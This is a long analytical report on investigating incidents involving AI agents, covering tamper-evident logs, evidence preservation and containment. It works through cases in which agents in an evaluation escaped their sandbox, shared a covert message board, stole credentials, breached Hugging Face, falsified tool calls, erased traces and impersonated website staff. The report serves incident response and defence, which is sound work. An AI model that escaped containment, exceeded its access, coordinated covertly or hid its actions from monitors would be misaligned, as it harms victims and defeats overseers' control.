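HANSARD is still only a design, which Sardianos and colleagues describe as "an architecture, not a system". They leave open whether an operator could record this much at full production speed. Replay may also be impossible when an outside company provides the model and changes it without notice.

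### Other designs from 2026

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) responds directly to the July attack, but Brömme has not tested his design either. He proposes converting selected events into a standard format, fingerprinting them and publishing the fingerprints on a blockchain. Without the standard format, two systems could write the same event with different spacing or field order and produce different fingerprints. Routine messages would go into periodic batches, while the fingerprints of approvals, privilege changes and external tool calls could be published immediately.

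Brömme notes that publication proves a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be much older. When several agents publish at once, the order on the blockchain may reflect fees and delays, so the recorder has to number the events itself. He also warns that a compromised recorder could suppress the real message and publish the fingerprint of a harmless substitute.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a prototype of their recorder, written in about 1,500 lines of code. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. In tests on mostly artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show two versions of the log, with no false alarms. That result follows from the mathematics, so the low overhead is more informative. Searching the structured entries for the decisions of safety rules returned only relevant results, while about 1%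 of the results from a plain text search were relevant. The team states that the recorder doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) presents a tool for investigating incidents that cross company boundaries and involve agents communicating through Agent2Agent (A2A), a common protocol. The tool collects selected records into a file, along with the links between them, such as which request produced which document. It computes a Merkle root over the records and links, then signs the root together with a fingerprint of the whole file. Investigators can later check the file without access to either company's systems.

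The team ran 240 exchanges on one laptop, with a small language model choosing the actions. Half contained one of six suspicious conditions, such as an agent using a capability it had not declared, and half were harmless counterparts. The tool flagged all 120 suspicious exchanges and none of the harmless ones. A typical check took 1.61 milliseconds, rising to about 31 milliseconds for a file with 1,000 records and links.

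These results show that the tool works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a real incident. The model chose the same action in all 20 runs of each condition, so the 240 runs amount to 12 situations repeated 20 times. Alshammari and colleagues also did not systematically tamper with finished files, although the signature is meant to reveal such tampering. The tool does not detect omitted events, a compromised recorder or false records that are consistent with one another, and it does not include the protected storage that the files would need.

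### What to record

For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need when someone has compromised an agent. Combined with the fields that Zhao and Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend, their list comes to roughly this:

| What to record | What it helps investigators establish |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including retrieved documents and their origin | Whether outside text diverted the agent |
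| Versions of the model, tools and safety rules, and the standing instructions | Which system acted, and whether someone had changed it |
| The chain of thought | What the agent appeared to be trying to do |
| Each tool call's exact parameters and the result returned | What the agent did, and to what |
| Everything read from or written to memory | Whether an earlier session planted an instruction |
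| The identity and permissions used, and who delegated the task | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Human approvals, with the text the person saw | What the person actually approved |

Details that seem minor can decide a case. Zhao points out that one current draft standard requires a log to name the action requested but not parameters such as the recipient. A log could meet that requirement by recording that an agent sent an email, but not who received it.

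The experts' list includes the chain of thought, but Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out. They argue that reasoning varies between models, that logging it raises privacy and ownership problems, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Sardianos and colleagues would log it but never treat it as proof of a cause. Theirs is the most sensible approach for an investigation, given how much the July agents' reasoning revealed. When a provider withholds the reasoning, the operator should at least record that it is missing.

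### Storage, privacy and secrecy

The protective data takes little space to store. At 512 bytes per event, it would add about 2.2 GB a day to the log in the example. Full contexts can take much more, because an agent's model may receive a long history again at every step. Storing each document once and referring to it by its fingerprint would avoid much of the repetition. Sardianos and colleagues also suggest keeping fingerprints for years but the contents for a shorter time.

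Complete logs also contain personal data, trade secrets and passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential material in its incident report. Their list includes the tokens that agents use to log in, but storing working tokens would make the log a target for the next intruder. Storing a fingerprint of each token instead would usually be enough to match it with other records.

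Encrypting each event with a separate key can limit what investigators see. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a key for each batch from a master secret, and then a key for each event from the batch key. A company can therefore hand over three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This method relies on cooperation, because anyone who obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. The company also chooses which events to hand over, which is a serious weakness when its conduct is in question.

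Deletion is harder to reconcile with a permanent log. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their fingerprints and the decisions made. The chain still passes its checks, and the log records the erasure. Investigators can prove that an agent made a request and that the server allowed it, but they can no longer read the erased contents. An instruction planted in an agent's memory may do harm months later, so operators need to allow for slow compromises when they set the erasure date.

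## Containing the system and preserving evidence in the first hours

A tamper-evident log protects only what its recorder has already captured. When an alert comes in, much of the remaining evidence is in the memory and on the disks of machines that are still running, and responders can easily destroy it while trying to stop the harm. If an AI system is the suspect, they should work in roughly this order:

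1. Stop the harm, using the measure that destroys the least evidence.
2. Cut the suspect system's access to the records and to the channels the responders are using.
3. Copy the evidence that will disappear soonest.
4. Make every other change, such as deleting accounts, rebuilding machines or replacing the model.

Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents is similar. Its responders contain the problem first, aim to reduce active harm within an hour, and investigate in parallel. Microsoft suggests disabling a feature, adding a content filter or throttling access. Those measures suit a chatbot producing harmful text. An agent that has collected credentials can keep acting through other accounts, so responders also have to revoke the credentials and block the agent's network connections.

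The second step comes before any copying because responders may otherwise copy a log that the suspect system has just changed. They should also switch off automatic deletion at this point. Microsoft points out that AI systems often keep few logs, and only for a short time, to protect users' privacy, so some evidence may soon be deleted.

### What disappears first

The third step follows what investigators call the order of volatility, which means collecting first whatever will disappear soonest. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), usually known as RFC 3227, gives an example for a typical computer. Collection starts with the processor's registers and cache, which change constantly. The main memory, the list of running programs and the network tables come next, followed by temporary files and then the disk. Logs held on other machines, the layout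 of the network and archived backups come last. The guidelines also recommend making an exact copy of each disk and analysing a second copy, because analysis alters details such as the time someone last opened a file.

Two warnings in a 2001 draft of the same guidelines, Brezinski and Killalea's *Evidence Collection and Archiving*, are especially relevant to AI agents. The first is not to shut a machine down before collecting the evidence, partly because an attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy that evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that some of the July agents had left scripts running to send information to the message board after the agents' runs ended. Those scripts reported on the test's scorer and destroyed nothing, but an agent could leave a more harmful program running in the same way.

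The second warning is not to trust the programs on the suspect machine. By July 9, according to OpenAI, two agents had full control of the virtual machines surrounding their containers. An agent with that control might have altered the output of a copying tool running inside the machine. Responders need to copy from a layer the agent hasn't reached, for example by having the cloud provider's systems duplicate the disk.

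Existing forensic guides, including NIST's SP 800-86, already deal with volatile evidence, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that they don't describe the evidence peculiar to AI systems in enough detail. They propose an order with nine levels:

| Evidence, most volatile first | How long it lasts | How responders can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory: activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and cached state (results it keeps for reuse) | Often less than one request | Seldom possible, and usually only with tools installed beforehand |
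| The assembled context: everything the model received for one step, including standing instructions and retrieved documents | Usually until the request ends, unless something logs it | From the software that runs the model |
| Tool calls and network traffic in transit | Moments | From a network capture that is already running |
| Main memory of the host machine | Until a restart | By copying the memory, though few tools can interpret an agent's data in it |
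| Logs of requests and responses | Until someone deletes them | By copying them, if logging was on |
| Document collections the system searches | Until the next change | By making a dated copy |
| Saved agent transcripts and memory | Varies with the software | From the harness or its storage |
| Model weights and saved training versions | Long | From whoever holds the model |
| Training data and records of how the developer made the model | Longest | Usually only from the developer |

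Of the items near the top of this list, the assembled context is the most useful to save. Investigators can rarely recover chip memory, and anyone who has the exact weights, context and settings can recompute most of it anyway. If nobody saved the context, investigators may never learn which sentence the agent was responding to. Configuration lasts longer, but routine updates overwrite it, so responders should make early copies of the versions in use.

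Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the most durable evidence, such as the weights and training data, is often the best for explaining the cause, but the victim usually can't access it. They propose "model version attestation" because the provider may update the model before anyone outside can examine it. The attestation is a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a particular behaviour to the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents behind it. Without such a record, the victim should immediately ask the developer to keep the version that was running.

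Their list ranks evidence by how fast it disappears without interference. If the suspect system is still active, responders also have to consider what it can alter. Saved transcripts come seventh, but if an agent has administrator rights over their storage, they may be at greater risk than the memory of a machine the agent can't reach. Responders who can't cut off that access quickly should copy the transcripts first.

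Investigators should fingerprint each item when they collect it, store it where nobody can change it, and log every transfer. This log is the chain of custody, which records who held each item, when, and what they did with it.

### Pausing, rolling back and rebuilding

Responders can stop an agent at several levels. If they pause the harness, the model receives no more requests and can't issue new commands, but programs the agent started in the background keep running. Freezing the whole virtual machine stops those programs too, and lets responders save its memory and disk together. Killing the run may be faster, but it discards the memory and often the temporary files.

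Pausing only the harness would have been risky in July, because background programs might have kept running. Wijk and colleagues describe one that posted to the message board about three and a half hours after the last entry in its agent's transcript. They think the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but the program may have continued after the agent stopped. Restarts also destroyed evidence. Before any responder stepped in on July 19, container resets had already erased the record of an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

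Freezing a run is a better default than killing it. Killing it is justified when the agent is still doing serious harm and responders can't isolate it in time.

Responders to a human break-in sometimes watch the intruder before acting, so that they can find every foothold and close them all together. Waiting is much more dangerous with agents that can spread as fast as those in the Hugging Face attack. But stopping agents one at a time may alert the others. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent built a program that sent regular messages to the board, so that other agents could tell when its container had reset. After Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, another agent posted that a stolen token no longer worked. When agents share a channel, responders should try to freeze all of them at once, including those that have done nothing suspicious yet.

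Rolling a model back to an earlier version may make a public service safe again, but only if that version predates the problem. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the July activity had trained while agents could already use a message board and reach the internet. A version saved late in that period might have learned the same habits. Before any rollback, responders need to save the suspect version with its settings and standing instructions. In the European Union, a provider may also have to inform the authorities first.

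Rebuilding a machine usually destroys the most evidence, because it clears the memory and also replaces the disk's contents. Where possible, responders should take the old machine out of service, keep its storage, and build the replacement somewhere else. This uses some storage space and delays recovery very little.

### Channels the suspect cannot read

OpenAI says that by the afternoon of July 12, agents held every type of access token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. OpenAI reports that the agents accessed the platform, but does not report that they read any discussion of the break-in. Agents also stole the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool on July 19.

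An agent that could read the responders' messages could track which accounts they had found and which machines they planned to wipe. If it could also send messages, it might impersonate a colleague and call off a shutdown. Responders therefore need accounts outside the company's normal login system, on devices the suspect system has never accessed, and they should confirm major decisions by voice. They have to set this up in advance, because they can't safely use a compromised channel to agree on a new one.

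The responders' AI assistants need the same separation. Microsoft uses AI to summarise its responders' discussions during an incident, and Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with AI. Such an assistant may have access to nearly everything the responders know. If it is a separate copy of the suspect model, it could share information with the suspect agents through a common memory, document store or message board, though it wouldn't do so automatically. OpenAI had meant to isolate its July agents from one another, but they found each other through a service for downloading software.

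Responders should run any AI assistant they use on a model unrelated to the suspect system and keep its notes on separate storage. Because text from the suspect system may contain instructions, the assistant should not be able to revoke accounts, delete files or send messages itself.

### OpenAI's response, June 27 to July 29

On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took administrator control of Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program probes many machines for open network connections. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

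OpenAI doesn't say why the run was allowed to continue. The alert may have looked routine, because scanning is unsurprising in a test of hacking ability. The only benefit of continuing was that the evaluation wasn't interrupted, and it left the agents with administrator control. By June 29 they were running their own code on Artifactory, and late on July 4 their heavy use of the service knocked it offline.

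The outage led to a much better response. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a full compromise. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

Accounts differ on what happened to the agents' messages. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the company deleted them. Wijk and colleagues were told that the switch to a fresh version erased all messages on the board. Most likely, the messages vanished from the live service but survived in the preserved storage. OpenAI later quoted a message from May 12 and dated it to the minute, so at least some of the record survived. Outside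 investigators saw very little of it. Wijk and colleagues had only one transcript from before the rebuild.

Preserving the storage did not ensure that the right people knew what it contained. Around May 26, an internal team had noticed an agent using the board and gaining unauthorized internet access, and responders identified the board again on June 27. Yet OpenAI concedes that in early July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the May observation among several chances the company missed.

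This gap affected the repairs, which were sensible for a hacked server but left the agents' own behaviour unchanged. OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted what agents could request from Artifactory.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and agents had reached the public internet again by 00:06 on July 8. Later that day they set up a new message board by a different method. The rebuild had cleared the old messages from the service but could not remove what the research model had learned while the old board was available. If the leaders had known about the board, they would have had good reason to delay the restart and read the preserved messages first.

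The next alert that led to a response came from the monitoring tool at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read the company's stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created another administrator account. OpenAI's timeline also records that temporary machines and storage volumes the agents had created were deleted at 17:11, but not who or what deleted them or whether anyone had copied them first.

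OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, which check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In hindsight, OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

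If the 30-minute rule had also covered the security alerts, it would have stopped the June 27 run, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. On July 19 it would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets. But staff would first have had to know what to pause, and they linked that alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by task or type of agent, and plans to specify who may order a pause, isolate systems and approve a restart. Pausing must also cause little enough disruption that staff can do it on weak evidence, which is another reason to freeze runs in a form they can resume.

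On July 20 responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and shut down six of their temporary machines. They wiped and reinstalled the servers they knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage. These steps closed the known ways for the agents to get back in, but put evidence at risk. Although disabling a repository can leave its contents intact, reinstalling a server erases its memory and usually its disk. OpenAI's technical report mentions preserving storage on July 5, but doesn't say whether responders copied these servers before wiping them.

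Responders were more careful with the stolen material that the agents had been storing in an outside company's public file service. OpenAI set up a controlled process to preserve those files as well as remove them. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files, which prompted the call that revealed the two companies were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had only deleted the files, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

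By July 23 OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked the weights. It then found another saved version, still in light use, and shut that down on July 29, ten days after the alert. Responders need a complete list of a model's copies and the jobs using them to be sure they have stopped it.

OpenAI kept the model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack as evidence, but told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Neither the outside team nor OpenAI's own researchers could question the model or rerun it to test an explanation. Restricting ordinary research access was reasonable because the model had repeatedly broken out of its test environment. But even with the stored weights encrypted, OpenAI could have let investigators examine a supervised copy on machines with no network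 connection, without returning the model to the systems it had attacked.

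## Evidence from records the system cannot reach

Investigators who can't rerun a suspect system can still check its account against out-of-band records, which other machines and organisations made of the same events. Networks, cloud providers and websites already keep many of these records to find faults or charge customers. Similarly, a satellite operator happened to hold connection data for the missing airliner MH370. Nobody designed these records for investigating AI agents, so each covers only part of what an agent does.

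### What each source can show

A network flow record lists the two addresses in a connection, the times, and the amount of data sent each way. Network equipment writes it, so an agent that controls only its own container can't edit it. The record doesn't include the data itself, but the amount can still be useful evidence. On the evening of July 12, according to OpenAI, an agent used Artifactory, the company's internal software service, to download a 731 MB private file from a Hugging Face user's account. If the agent's transcript had shown only a routine software installation at that time, a flow record showing a transfer of that size would have been a reason to doubt the transcript.

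Artifactory also illustrates the main weakness of flow records. OpenAI allowed its agents to contact the service, which then contacted the internet for them. Records from the agents' side would show only permitted connections, while those from the internet side would show the outside addresses but not which agent had asked for them. Investigators would have to match the two sets of records by time and size, which is difficult when hundreds of agents use the service at once.

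The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer. It can copy a virtual machine's memory and disk from outside, and log when the machine started and stopped. Two of the July agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers, but that doesn't normally give control of the hypervisor underneath. The copies contain only raw memory and numbered disk blocks. To turn these into a list of files and running programs, investigators need to know how the operating system arranges them, and an agent with full control inside the machine can disturb that arrangement. The hypervisor also can't record commands the agent ran on somebody else's servers.

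Cloud audit logs record requests to create a machine, change a permission or read a stored secret, along with the account that made each request. Identity logs do the same for logins and for access tokens, the digital passes that programs present to one another. The account named in a log may not identify the user, as with the credential that many of OpenAI's agents shared. On July 13, agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens and forged a token that the service accepted. A log could record what they did next accurately but under the wrong name.

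Billing records are hard for an AI system to reach, but they lack detail. A cloud provider meters processor time, storage and traffic to charge for them, and normally keeps the measurements in its own systems. On July 19 agents created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among machines, in OpenAI's cloud account. If an agent deleted load balancers like these and the customer's logs of them, the provider would probably still charge for the hours they had run. The invoice wouldn't show what they were for, and a few minutes of use could be too small to notice in a daily total.

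When one company runs an agent on a model that another company hosts, the model's provider has its own record of the requests. To bill for them, it needs to record at least the account, the time and the amount of text. If it also keeps the contents, investigators can compare what the model received and wrote with the transcript held by the company that ran the agent. The provider can see only what the harness reported to the model about the tools, not what the tools did.

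These records may not exist, or a party under investigation may hold them. On July 16 Hugging Face thought its intruder was using either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A provider would have had request records for a hosted model, but the intruder might have had the only records for an open-weight one. In fact the developer was running its own models, so the request records belonged to the organisation that investigators would later question.

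The organisations an agent contacts, including its victims, can keep exact copies of what it sent them. The New York Times, in a report quoted by Willison (2026), described 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through a form on the US State Department's website. The recipient of such applications can count and date them, but has to guess what the agent was trying to achieve.

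### Comparing two views

In 2005 Yi-Min Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied the idea of an independent record in Strider GhostBuster, a tool that looked for malicious programs that hide their own files. Such a program intercepts requests for a list of files and removes its own from the results. GhostBuster made one list by requesting it from the running system in the ordinary way. It made a second by reading the disk's underlying index directly or, more thoroughly, by starting the computer from a clean CD and scanning the disk from there. If a file appeared only on the second list, something was probably hiding it. Because the tool looked for this difference, it didn't need to recognise the malicious program.

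Investigators can produce the second list quickly by reading the index directly, but they do so on the infected machine, where a program with deep enough control could falsify that list too. Using the CD avoids this problem but requires a restart, and any files that legitimate programs write between the two scans also appear as differences.

For an AI agent, the transcript is the inside account. Investigators match its entries against an outside record of the same period, using whatever details both contain, such as the time, destination, account or file size. They then try to explain any entries in either record that don't match. Before comparing times, they have to align the clocks. Suppose an upload is recorded at 14:02:10 in the transcript and at 14:02:13 by the website that received it. If every other upload shows the same gap, one clock is three seconds ahead and investigators can correct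 for it. A difference between the clocks wouldn't explain a single upload that is off by four minutes.

| Transcript | Outside record | Explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a download | Shows a connection of the right size at the right time | The download probably happened, though the contents may differ |
| Shows no network use | Shows a large transfer | A falsified tool call, a background program, or another agent on the same machine |
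| Shows a successful download | Shows no connection | An invented result, a copy already stored nearby, or a gap in the network record |
| Shows nothing | Shows nothing | Nothing happened, or it happened by a route that neither record covers |

This method would have helped most with the July transcripts in the case described in the second row. Wijk and colleagues recognised the falsified tool calls because the outputs were absurd. A flow record could expose a falsified call even if its output was plausible, provided that the real command had used the network.

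The two accounts also have to be actually separate. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Ralph Langner's 2013 analysis, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes a version that recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure inside the machines. Neither the operators' screens nor the automatic alarms indicated a problem. Both took their readings from controllers that Stuxnet had taken over, so more screens wouldn't have helped. A dashboard built from an agent's own logs has the same defect, however many people watch it.

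Stuxnet also hid its changes from engineers who inspected a controller through an infected computer. They could have found the changes by inspecting the same controller from a clean computer, which is essentially GhostBuster's comparison. International inspectors were visiting the plant and counting centrifuges in person, and their count of machines in operation fell during late 2009. Stuxnet couldn't falsify that count, but the inspectors couldn't have identified Stuxnet from it, and the fall may have had several causes.

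### Tracing the July attack to OpenAI

In July 2026, Hugging Face had an outside account of the attack and OpenAI had an inside account, but for several days neither company knew that the two accounts described the same attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort through its security telemetry and connect suspicious signals. Its July 16 disclosure described many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, apparently run with software made for security research. The company couldn't say which model was involved or who was running it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. When OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on July 19, nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

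The two companies connected their findings on July 20, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials in files OpenAI had preserved from the agents' outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its response to the intrusion. It then reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

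The credential match is the weakest of the three, because the agents began with Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet, including 14 from a public dataset, and anybody could have copied those. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two replaced credentials were among them, and it concludes only that the match made a shared incident "possible". The storage account is stronger evidence, since agents used it throughout July 9 to 13 to hold credentials and attack files. But they got into it with an exposed credential too, so another intruder could have done the same. The hostname is probably the strongest evidence, because it belonged to a service inside OpenAI's research environment, and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it. All three matches are unlikely to have occurred together by coincidence.

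Together, the matches were good evidence that the attack had passed through OpenAI's systems. They didn't rule out a human intruder who had broken into those systems and used them as a relay. Investigators needed the agents' transcripts to exclude that possibility.

The companies might have made the connection sooner if Hugging Face's disclosure had included hostnames, account names or other details that readers could look up in their own logs. If Hugging Face had already found the Artifactory hostname by July 17 and had shared it when OpenAI called, OpenAI could have started looking two days before its agents took over more of its infrastructure. Publishing such details can warn the intruder or expose other people's accounts, so victims have reasons to withhold them. As a partial solution, companies can exchange cryptographic fingerprints of the credentials in their records and look for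 matches, without revealing the credentials that don't match. This works for long random credentials but protects account names poorly, because the other side can guess a name and check whether its fingerprint matches.

### How independent is Hugging Face's reconstruction?

On July 27 Hugging Face published a timeline of the attack that, as quoted by Schneier, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. It is the fullest account from the victim's side, but it did not necessarily come from the victim's own logs.

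Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions mostly from records the agents could reach. These were the agents' logs on an outside sandbox, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents had gained full control of that sandbox and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs while it was fighting off the intrusion. It then checked actions against its own platform logs, particularly those from its API (the interface through which programs use the site) and from the machines that process datasets.

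How much they could check varied over the five days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
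| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access and cleaning up |

The agents ran no commands on Hugging Face's production servers until the afternoon of July 11. They took 4,914 actions, about 28% of the total, in the first two days. Hugging Face's logs could confirm little of this activity beyond visits to its public website and API, such as when an agent tested whether an exposed credential still worked.

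From July 11, Hugging Face's own logs could confirm much more, because the agents used a public dataset on its site to send instructions to the machines they had taken over and to collect the results. Hugging Face's servers handled each upload, so its API logs could independently show when something arrived and which account sent it. If the same text appears in the sandbox logs and in an uploaded file, the match confirms that the text was uploaded but not that it is true, because agents or their programs wrote both copies.

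Hugging Face's summary doesn't give the number of the 17,600 actions that had a counterpart in its own logs. The list is also incomplete. The company deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted programs the agents had used, and the list begins on July 9, a day after agents reached the internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a separate reconstruction from public evidence, reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work, and noze's entry for July 13 includes cleanup.

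The agents probably didn't invent much of the sandbox log. They had no obvious reason to expect that Hugging Face would ever read it, and a fabricated log would have contradicted the platform records at many points. Missing entries are a more realistic worry, and Modal's records could help identify them. The company says its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", so any records it kept outside the customer's sandbox, such as network traffic and running time, should have been out of the agents' reach. Hugging Face's summary doesn't mention any such records.

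Compared with the inside account, the outside one was weakest on the agents' motives and how many of them took part. Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Hugging Face's timeline also refers to "the agent", whereas Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 participants. From outside, hundreds of agents sharing tools and one base can easily look like a single busy intruder. The transcripts deserve more weight on both points because motives and the division of labour leave few traces in a victim's logs.

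Other parts of the two companies' accounts differ without conflicting. Hugging Face says that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, while OpenAI says that its agents downloaded four private code repositories. The repositories were Hugging Face's own code, not customer content.

### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

A smaller case from October 2026 also has an account from each side. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes three events during an alignment evaluation run by another organisation, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI, which publishes data and benchmarks on AI, found that agents had probed its site and impersonated its staff but had not accessed private data.

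Trajectory Labs published its own report on the same day, November 13. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for benchmark answers that didn't exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to slip commands to its database into an ordinary request (a technique called SQL injection), and posed as Epoch AI employees, using real names and job titles. Trajectory Labs then redirected them to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the live site's numerical address and went back to the live site twice.

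Each organisation could see something the other couldn't. A website's logs can show a request made in an employee's name, but not the instruction telling the sender never to stop. To someone unaware of that instruction, the requests look like the work of a determined human attacker. The evaluator knew the instruction and had set up the copy of the site, but an evaluator who trusts such a setup may wrongly believe that the agents have left the real site. Traffic arriving at the live site is direct evidence that they haven't.

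Neely thinks that each organisation was more candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, and Trajectory Labs did admit to an embarrassing gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. But the two organisations published on the same day, which suggests that they had been in contact beforehand, so agreement between their reports is weaker evidence than agreement between their logs. Neely also notes that both had reputational reasons to be open. A company with more to lose might not publish a report at all.

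### Searching for agents in public records

Outside investigators can sometimes begin an investigation without help from the developer or the victim. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, has looked for agents in the records of public web services.

One of these services is urlquery.net, which visits web addresses for its users to check whether they are dangerous and keeps a report of each visit. Agents with limited internet access used it to reach pages they couldn't open themselves. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. The scans include attempts to hack three public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health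 and Welfare. The agents appear to have been doing ordinary research tasks, and turned to hacking when they couldn't get the data by normal means. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the attempts succeeded.

Cable and colleagues compared the scans with another public record to work out whose agents these were. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026) had reported about 18,000 posts on a small German volunteer wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The collusion.wiki investigators believe that these agents were distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had noticed the posts and said nothing. OpenAI later confirmed publicly that the agents were its own. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three hacking attempts to these agents by their shared targets, methods and timing, but didn't make the same direct link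 for the attempt on the university.

Thousands of urlquery scans used one distinctive technique, and that traffic and the activity on the wiki collapsed on the same day. Separate operators might copy each other's methods, but they would have no obvious reason to stop on the same day.

The agents could write to the wiki and impersonated its moderators, while the real owner deleted some of their messages. A post that is present is evidence that someone wrote it, but the name on it is weak evidence of who did. A missing post may never have existed, or the agents or the owner may have removed it. urlquery's reports are more reliable because the service itself recorded each visit, although the agents chose the addresses.

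A week later the team published a second investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which used Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages at a user's request. On June 17 agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one with a crude, unsuccessful SQL injection. The team could identify the likely task without any transcript. The requests used code numbers for a particular school year, a measure of race-related bullying and four southern states, and these match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google.

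That is strong evidence of what the agents were doing, but not of who was running them, since anyone can run a public benchmark. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used combinations of the same code numbers. The tag suggests OpenAI, but the sender wrote it, so it counts only as the agent's own claim about its origin.

The team was more cautious about a similar case in Canada. The archive had captured 899 requests to the national library's search service, seemingly about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them contained attacks. The methods and dates resembled activity the team had already attributed to OpenAI, but Cable and colleagues made no confident attribution. Later evidence supports their restraint. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report from October 14 in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, from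 three other developers, tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. If models from several companies try to evade restrictions when a task is hard, similar behaviour is weak evidence of who is running them. Two other volunteer reports from that month describe apparent agent activity and list both the model and the operator as unknown.

Public traces are also weak evidence that something did not happen. Cable and colleagues point out that urlquery allows private scans, which could conceal a successful attack. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours on public data about the same wave of activity and did find successful access to staging environments, the test versions of websites that developers use before release. They also found that some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so they couldn't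 rule out access to sensitive data.

The organisations that the agents visited can fill some of these gaps from their own logs, once they know to look. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did so after the reports about other sites. In a statement that Willison quoted in October, it confirmed that OpenAI's agents had also been active on its platforms and had edited its wikis.

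## Testing whether the record is complete

Developers have too many transcripts to hand them all over after an incident, so they search for the relevant ones and miss what nobody thought to look for. Investigators can therefore draw the wrong conclusions even when every record they receive is genuine. If the developer searched for break-ins, investigators will read about the agents that broke in but may never learn that another agent was assigning them the work.

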